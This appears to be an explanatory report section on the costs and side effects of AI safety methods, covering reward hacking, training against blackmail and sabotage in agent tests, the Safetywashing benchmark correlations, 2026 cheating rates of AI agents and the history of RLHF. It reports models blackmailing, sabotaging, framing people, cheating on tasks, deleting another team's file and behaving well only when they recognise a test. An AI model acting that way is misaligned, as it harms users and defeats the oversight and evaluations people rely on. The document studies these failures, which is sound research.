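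The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, received rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes why DeepSeek dropped them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a learned reward model also leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model adds work.

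DeepSeek had a similar problem with a learned reward for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model can learn to score higher on such a reward while getting worse at complex reasoning. Automatic checks avoid much of this problem for mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that R1 learned to correct its own mistakes when it was rewarded for outcomes, and that rewarding every step might have prevented it from learning to do so.

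Other developers seem to have made the same choice. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on outcome rewards, and that scores for individual steps are often noisy. The paper still tries to make step rewards work, to improve reasoning. Companies don't publish all their methods, so some may use step rewards privately.

Part of the explanation is that the 2023 experiment left out the hard part, which is using the reward models to train the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not do this, and used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. A reward model that wrongly approves one solution in a thousand does limited damage when the solutions come from a model that wasn't trained on its scores. Reinforcement learning gives the model thousands of chances to find that weakness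 and rewards it each time it does.

AE Studio's argument assumes that developers will adopt a method without persuasion if it adds capability. Process supervision added capability in a careful test, but developers still preferred an alternative that was cheaper and easier to scale. Adoption therefore depends on how a method compares with the best alternative at full scale. Low adoption also limits the harm, since a method that few developers use probably hasn't brought advanced AI much closer.

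### Changing what a model reads about AI

Some recent methods try to improve alignment by adding text to a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word). They suspected that models learn bad behaviour partly from stories and articles about dangerous AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text plus a small share (about 1%) of invented documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well.

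The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the other model 9%. On scenarios from sources that had supplied no training documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. Filtering most discussion of AI out of the training data helped less, reducing the rates from 45% to 31% and from 40% to 22%. The difference between the two models remained after the usual training that turns a base model into an assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

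This design measures the tax well, because the models had nearly the same training apart from the added documents. After assistant training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability tests. The model trained on the documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two trained on them only in the last tenth or last hundredth of base training averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax and describe the scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as largely unchanged. That is true of the model trained on the documents throughout, which scored 51% compared with the ordinary model's 53%, but the two trained on them late both scored 47%.

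A loss of two to four points might seem large to a company competing for customers, but it might be partly due to chance. The team could not afford to repeat the training runs, each of which took about 20,000 hours on a leading AI chip. They also expect better mixtures of documents to reduce the loss. Adding the documents late in training looks most attractive in practice, because a company can do this with an existing model. After assistant training, the version trained on the documents only in the last 1% of training took the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on them throughout.

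The scenarios are much simpler than the work of a real agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used more demanding tests on Anthropic's own models. In these, an AI agent gets a chance to reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

The team first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

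A dataset of 3 million tokens matched that result, which had taken 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. In the smaller dataset's conversations, the user rather than the assistant faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

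The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, while training directly on situations resembling the test had brought little benefit outside it. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% without targeting blackmail, and the improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

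The clearest result about the alignment tax is that the method adds little to development costs. Three million tokens is a tiny amount of training, so a company has little to gain by leaving it out. However, a misalignment rate doesn't measure lost ability. Measuring the performance tax would require comparing scores on ordinary tasks between models trained with and without the advice. The method also seems less likely than RLHF to speed up AI, since advice on ethical dilemmas contains little that would help a model write code.

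Developers may have to keep updating safety training, because it has to cover new kinds of work as companies expand outcome-based training to them. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved largely because its safety training consisted mostly of chat, while people had begun to use it as an agent. Adding tools to the harmlessness exercises helped, even though the model never needed them. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

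A low score on these tests also cannot show that the same training would work on far more capable systems. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. Later models may have, and a model can behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test.

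## Statistical studies of whether safety scores track general capability

Training experiments compare versions of a single model. Scores of many finished models on standard tests also provide evidence, and they are easier to gather. If the models with the best safety scores are nearly always the most capable ones, a developer can raise its safety score just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in benchmarks presented as measures of safety. Dan Hendrycks had the idea for the study. He and Woodside had already argued that safety research should avoid adding to general capabilities.

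### Calculating the correlation

The method has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense. This gives a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
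3. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most (with the squares of the weights adding up to 1). A model's value on this sum is its capabilities score.
4. Reverse safety scores where necessary so that higher means safer, then calculate the Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark and the capabilities score.

Ren and colleagues did this separately for 27 base models and 26 chat models. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance in the base models' capability results and 70.8% in the chat models', so a single number for each model captures most of the differences in capability results.

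Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. The table pairs five real capabilities scores from the study with invented safety scores.

| Chat model | Capabilities score | Rank | Safety score | Rank | d² |
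|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 | 1 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 | 2 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 | 3 | 61 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 | 4 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. With so few models, one unusual result can change the conclusion. If Llama-2 7B had come first on safety instead of third, the squared differences would add up to 14 and the correlation would be 30%.

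### Which safety scores rise with capability

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Among chat models, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability, chat models |
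|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, according to a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
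| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Is about as confident as it is accurate | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

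Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. The case is strong for MT-Bench. Its correlation with the capabilities score is 78.7%, close to the 83% average for the 12 capability benchmarks, even though their correlations are raised by the score being computed from them. The case is less clear for Chatbot Arena, whose correlation of 62.1% is below the 67.5% yardstick.

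Some of the negative correlations are unsurprising, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more informative. The correlation was almost the same in base models (−65.6%), so chat training can't be the only reason more capable models flatter more. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% in base models but only −31.4% in chat models. More capable base models were much easier to push into harmful answers, and chat training seems to have weakened that relationship.

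Where a safety score correlates negatively with general capability, ordinary progress in AI makes that safety problem worse. Developers who want to fix it have to make a separate effort, so such problems are a natural place to look for an alignment tax worth reducing.

### What a funder might be paying for

Across chat models, TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 83.1% with the amount of compute used in training. If a funder offered a prize for raising these scores by ten points, an applicant could therefore win by training a larger model on more data, and the funder would have paid for capability. Ren and colleagues think some researchers already describe capabilities work as safety work because that description appeals to grantmakers.

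The prize could also waste money without doing any harm. If larger models would have gained nine of the ten points within two years anyway, a genuine safety method adds one lasting point and makes the other nine arrive earlier. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow.

A low correlation with capability isn't enough reason to favor a safety benchmark either, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation of about zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed the study's data and found that many of the benchmarks that don't track capability barely correlate with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. A funder who avoids benchmarks correlated with capability therefore still has to decide which kind of safety matters.

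### The effect of a method

The argument against the prize has a gap, because the correlation describes differences between finished models, while a grant pays for a method. Suppose a new kind of training adds ten points to the safety score of each of the five models in the worked example and leaves their capabilities unchanged. The rankings stay the same, so the correlation is still 80%, even though the method improved only safety.

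The study's own results on calibration are a real example. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Across chat models, doing well on it has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score is:

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time but always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33, where lower is better. If training teaches it to state 60% confidence, its score improves to 0.24, entirely because it is better calibrated. Another model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident scores 0.09, and it beats the retrained model only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on one model, but they object to using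 it to compare different models.

Safetywashing's conclusion about scalable oversight has a similar weakness. The paper finds that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two benchmarks used in oversight experiments, closely track capability. But those scores measure how well the models answer the questions themselves. An oversight experiment can instead measure how much a method helps a person judge a stronger model's answers, and the correlation doesn't show whether such a method adds capability. The paper is more convincing when it objects that many oversight methods mainly improve question answering. Process supervision, for example, became known for improving mathematics scores.

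### Measuring before and after

A funder who wants to know what a safety method does can measure safety and capability in the same model before and after using it. Any extra training may change both scores, so it also helps to have a control that gets the same amount of extra training without the safety method.

| Version of the model | Safety score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 70 |
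| Extra training without the safety method | 63 | 73 |
| Extra training with the safety method | 72 | 73 |

Compared with the control, the method raised the safety score by 9 points and did not raise the capability score. In a simple before-and-after comparison, it would appear to have raised safety by 12 points and capability by 3.

Studies need to measure both safety and capability, because a model with damaged capabilities can look safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring the two together, and checks its safety results with two automatic judges. AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models and found that Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-lowest GPQA score. It may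 have refused more often, or it may just have been bad at the tasks.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will stick to controlled comparisons. Early work on making image recognition robust to corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, as RMS calibration error does. This is a good argument about public leaderboards, where developers can enter whatever model they like, but a funder can refuse to pay for results that lack a controlled comparison.

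Even a careful comparison can miss a capabilities externality. A method that makes a product more pleasant to use, as InstructGPT did, may attract investment even if capability benchmarks show no gain. One experiment also can't establish what happens in larger models. Ren and colleagues recommend checking whether a technique makes safety improve with scale, which would mean repeating the comparison at several model sizes.

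### Capable models and careful developers

Correlations across models can also mislead because developers differ in more than the capability of their models. If the companies with the strongest models also spend the most on alignment, their models may be safer because of that spending.

This can't explain all of the results in *Safetywashing*. Base models have had no chat or safety training, but their capabilities still correlated 64.2% with MT-Bench and 69.7% with TruthfulQA. The problem is bigger for behaviour that depends on safety training, such as refusing harmful requests. The 26 chat models also came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5, which limited the sample's variety. The main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o, so it provides little evidence about the companies with the largest alignment teams.

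Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of capability from that of the developer. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. Among 20 models, capability had a correlation of 60% with success at customer-service tasks. Among 21 models, it had a correlation of −44% with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. That correlation weakened to −16% when the sample grew to 40.

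They then compared models from the same developer, using the six developers with at least four models each. Some correlations between capability and safety were positive and others negative, averaging −14% for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 26% for resisting jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores also differed considerably in safety from one developer to another. This suggests that training choices strongly affect safety, though there are too few models per developer to be sure.

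The study also shows how small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models, resisting harmful tasks had a correlation of −64% with correctly recognizing harmless behaviour, which looked like a trade-off between safety and excessive suspicion. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

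#### What the tests have in common

The largest follow-up supports part of Ren and colleagues' conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. The overall pattern held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

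Some safety tests are reasoning tests. One question in the bias benchmark BBQ describes a man and a woman who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks.

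The format of a test also affects how closely its scores correlate with those of other tests. Two benchmarks that both use a language model as the judge tend to rank models similarly, even when they are about different things. Format may therefore account for some of the correlations in *Safetywashing*, where most of the capability benchmarks were multiple-choice. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 81.2% when models chose from a list of answers, but 32.8% when they wrote their own and GPT-4o judged only whether these were true. It was 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative, a requirement that stops models from scoring well by declining to comment. But format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also correlates with capability, and it uses written answers and a language model as judge.

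People also disagree about which scores count as capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had analysed as a measure of alignment.

### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

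Data on more recent models allow a small check on whether stronger AI behaves better. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

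| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest public models were among those that cheated least, and several open-weight models, which tend to be weaker, did badly. But OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so the results fit equally well with capability reducing cheating or with these two companies training against it more effectively. Comparing Google's models with each other avoids part of this problem, and the two Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Google may have changed its safety training between generations as well as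 making the models more capable.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the July rates for five models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs, less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (11.4%), GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.4 (14.1%). By December, OpenAI's best models had lower rates than Anthropic's, though on different tasks. AISI's explanation is that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable the model is.

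## What RLHF and ChatGPT show about the side effects of safety research

The history of RLHF is the nearest thing to a test of how much a safety method speeds up the AI industry, since nobody can rerun that history without the method. Alignment researchers developed RLHF, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 drew a great deal of money and attention to AI. People who worry about capabilities externalities often give RLHF as their main example.

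### From an alignment project to a commercial standard

Paul Christiano described the early history of RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023. He first wrote about RLHF in 2015 and began working on it when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using feedback from a computer program, only to show that a model could learn from a practical amount of feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use people. The first project went surprisingly well, but an early version with language models did not look good enough to scale up.

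Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then formed a separate group under Ryan Lowe to apply it, and that group produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

ChatGPT came from another team, led by John Schulman, who described its origins on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. His team built a chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022. When GPT-4 finished training that August, people at OpenAI forgot about chat for a while. The team later combined its chat data with instruction-following data, and the result became ChatGPT.

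Other companies soon adopted the method. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) cites Meta's Llama 2, in which RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF Book's 2026 lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* presents RLHF as one standard stage of training among several.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano's case for having done this work goes roughly like this:

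1. The simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge the consequences of a model's actions and train it towards the actions they rate highly.
2. Simple versions of this may fail. Consequences are hard to judge, and an AI might behave well only until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.
3. Many proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also train models on expensive human judgements.
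4. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems.
5. Building the basic version would show that it was practical, expose its real failures and give researchers the tools to work on remedies.
6. The cost was small. RLHF mattered little to profits at first, and companies would have developed it anyway by the time it mattered a lot.

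He also answered several objections, including the view that people should avoid RLHF because it makes AI more useful. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it would make each tax do more damage. Similarly, keeping AI bad at doing what people want might slow its development while making the AI that people do build worse.

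He also wasn't persuaded by Tailcalled's complaint that RLHF hides problems, because he thought developers would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. Researchers can also use RLHF to produce failures worth studying, by training a model on a weak overseer's judgements and having a stronger overseer check the results.

Christiano accepted that if the whole approach can't work, most of the benefits aren't real. He wrote that RLHF research is not automatically alignment research or good on balance, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favoured work on failures too rare or serious to use in training, questions whose answers human judges can't check, and models that seem to contain information their answers leave out.

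### How much ChatGPT sped AI up

In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the sixth step. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano called the figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka disagreed partly about what to count. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment in 2023, most of it inside large companies. He guessed that this total varies by about half from year to year and that products account for half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed modest for the biggest AI product in years. Christiano then agreed that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2–5%.

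Another commenter thought the total was too high, because if four companies each invested $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 more people, when they employed only 100,000 to 200,000. But if Habryka's $10 billion figure is right, lowering the total would strengthen his argument, since $10 billion would be a larger share of the total.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much closer the ChatGPT release had brought AGI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously.

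The table shows what each view implies for RLHF. Christiano gave no figure for RLHF's share of the effect, so the 10% is an assumption. The last row uses the earlier example in which each lost year adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| AGI comes sooner because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| Share due to RLHF | 50% | 10% |
| AGI comes sooner because of RLHF | 4–8 weeks | 1–3 days |
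| Added risk | 0.15–0.31 points | 0.004–0.015 points |

To break even, RLHF research would have to reduce risk by up to 0.3 points on Habryka's figures and by almost nothing on Christiano's. Their disagreement about RLHF's share matters about as much as their disagreement about ChatGPT. Christiano guessed, in a footnote he added much later, that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

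GPT-4's release date provides a rough check on these estimates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. In October 2023, Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that without ChatGPT, there was a reasonable chance that GPT-4 would have drawn the same attention. If so, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by fifteen weeks at most. He also guessed that if people slowed AI by a year, half to two thirds of that delay would be lost later, because researchers would make the easy advances faster. If the same fraction of ChatGPT's fifteen-week speedup was lost, five to seven and a half weeks would remain, which is more than Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT and less than Habryka's. The growth in AI investment since then doesn't show which estimate is right, because GPT-4 and its successors would have attracted money too.

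Habryka worried even more about competition than about time. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and thought regulation would be much harder with both of them racing. A commenter replied that large companies often support rules that burden smaller rivals more than themselves, and that sudden, visible progress makes the public more willing to accept regulation. By October 2023, Christiano thought the world was preparing for AI much faster than it had before ChatGPT. He still guessed that the publicity had been bad on balance, though far less bad than speeding up AI in general.

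In the same interview, he argued that if gaining time for alignment were the only reason to want slower AI, alignment research could never do more harm than good. That is too strong, because in Soares's example, research on the parallelizable part of alignment uses up time that the serial part needs.

### Whether supervised training would have been enough

Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. Habryka responded by raising his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. But the number of users doesn't measure how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

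Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. He attributed its success to its conversational design, easy access, and the public not having noticed how far language models had come. Habryka replied that supervised training would have taken much more work and made it harder to stop the model from saying controversial things.

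Both looked to two earlier OpenAI models built on GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model outputs that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* and *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compare the two models.

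| Test | 002 (supervised) | 003 (RLHF) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying reviews, with four solved examples | 91.6% | 87.2% | Scale |
| English-language exam questions | 43.6% | 44.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Factual questions | 28.2% | 38.1% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Coding problems solved at the first attempt | 29.3% | 57.6% | Zheng and colleagues |

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) likewise found the two comparable on most language tasks, with the RLHF model worse on two. These results support Christiano, apart from those on factual questions and coding. But when Scale removed the solved examples from the review test, the RLHF model was over 30% more accurate than the other, and about as good as the other had been with examples. This is closer to how the public uses a chatbot, since hardly anyone types in four solved examples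 first. The RLHF model could also write poems that rhymed, which the other mostly could not. (Scale had supplied the human feedback for it, so it had an interest in the result.)

Evidence from people's preferences favours Habryka more strongly. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that adding RLHF to a supervised version of GPT-3 improved people's ratings more than making the model 130 times larger would have. But the supervised version had learned only from answers written by people. Text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, and some researchers would call its training a kind of RLHF. If methods this similar to RLHF count as alternatives to it, it is easier to believe that an alternative would have worked nearly as well.

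Schulman's account falls between the two positions. He did not think one round of training on human-written answers would have been enough to make ChatGPT, even from GPT-3.5. Several rounds, in which people edited the model's own outputs, could have come "pretty close", but doing this would have been "non-trivial". A chat interface on text-davinci-003 would also have come fairly close, although that model was worse at facts and at knowing its own limits. He thought the chat format itself helped, because the people who supplied training data had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

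#### Bing's Sydney

One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its worst behaviour. An experiment in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) fits this. When GPT-4 judged which answers were more harmless, a supervised English model lost to ChatGPT 45% of the time before RLHF and 24% after. In Chinese the drop was smaller, from 37% to 29%.

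Habryka's evidence included Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which became hostile towards some users. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, using RLHF instead of supervised training made the difference between an unsellable product and a successful one. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older supervised models did not.

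The comparison between Sydney and ChatGPT has since weakened. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Sydney ran on GPT-4, so it had a different base model from ChatGPT. Sydney also searched the web, where users tried to plant pages that would steer it. According to Schulman, OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 also sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they went through its full process for instruction-following models. Sydney's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that it lacked RLHF, and that claim still depends on Gwern's guess.

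Christiano's claim that supervised training would have worked "nearly as well" seems too generous for a product that millions of people use without instructions. Habryka's estimate of at least half is not well supported either, because OpenAI introduced the chat format and free access at the same time. Christiano's position also weakens his own side's case. If supervised training would have produced almost the same ChatGPT, RLHF did little to make that product safer, and nearly all of its safety value has to come from the research that followed.

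### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano was certain that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. He noted that Schulman had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and expected that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good without the earlier alignment work. Schulman has since confirmed that GPT-3 changed his direction. He also recalled that many people were thinking about chat, including at Google, which had published papers on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA. But he described those chatbots as more suited to entertainment than to practical work, so they are evidence of interest in chatbots, not of progress towards RLHF.

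Habryka replied that when ChatGPT came out, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system. Anthropic did, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which makes the absence of competitors more striking. He also thought Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

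*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* appeared after OpenAI published InstructGPT and said that the small model's performance should interest even people who cared only about capabilities. By then the commercial appeal was obvious. But OpenAI had already shown the method worked, so this reaction can't establish how soon others would have tried it unprompted.

One commenter tried to use Christiano's certainty against him, arguing that the early work achieved nothing if others would have built RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most science and engineering makes things happen sooner, and that anyone who finds a harm still has to weigh it against the benefits. In the 2023 interview he called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration".

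Developing a technique early can help safety more than products if safety researchers start using it before companies do. Suppose alignment researchers had RLHF working in 2019, companies first profited from it in 2022, and without the researchers' work companies would have built it themselves in 2023. Research on RLHF's failures then starts four years early, while products improve only one year early.

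However, Christiano conceded that much of the follow-up research did not work well on models as large as GPT-3, let alone on smaller ones. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. If such research could not begin until 2022, it too gained only one year in the example. Christiano considered this the most convincing argument that his early work had made little difference.

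### The record of interpretability

Hendrycks saw almost no capabilities externalities in interpretability research. The usual counterexamples are H3, a language model design from December 2022, and its successor, Hyena. In most language models, a mechanism called attention compares every token in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 largely replaces attention with a state space model, which carries information forward in a running summary, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation.

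*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a passage from the H3 paper that credits Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. According to the passage, this research inspired an informal sketch of how a small attention model could solve a recall task, such as reading "a 2, b 7" and answering "2" when "a" appears again. The influence is modest, and the sketch describes an attention model, not H3 itself.

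The Hyena paper gives more credit to research on how language models work internally. Its acknowledgements list three such papers among the influences that the work "would not have been possible without". But acknowledgements tend to be polite, and these don't identify any design choice that depended on those papers.

According to the case study, neither design was likely to bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter added that earlier papers had also credited interpretability with advances, but that none of those advances had contributed to the best models. In the comments on *a rocket interpretability analogy*, another writer warned that a paper introducing a technique is not good evidence that the technique works.

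This line of research went further than predicted in the case study. The later Mamba design builds on H3, and in 2024 the company AI21 combined Mamba with attention in its Jamba models. Interpretability therefore has at least a distant connection to commercial models, though Mamba's designers might well have developed it without knowing about induction heads. Hendrycks's claim of "almost no" externalities still seems closer to the truth than the claim that interpretability drives capabilities.

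Research can advance capabilities only slightly and still not be differentially good for safety. One critic in the same discussion argued that interpretability had improved alignment as little as it had improved capabilities, and that far more papers had used it to pursue capabilities than alignment. The critic recommended studying models' values in particular, because findings about values are less useful for building stronger AI. Another commenter replied that alignment could still benefit more from a shared discovery. A new way to make progress may help a field that has none much more than a field that already has several.

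### How far one history can go

RLHF came from a small alignment team and ended up in ChatGPT, one of the fastest-growing products ever, so the side effects of safety research are not always negligible. We can't tell from this history how large RLHF's side effect was, because the public got RLHF, a better base model, the chat format and free access at the same time.

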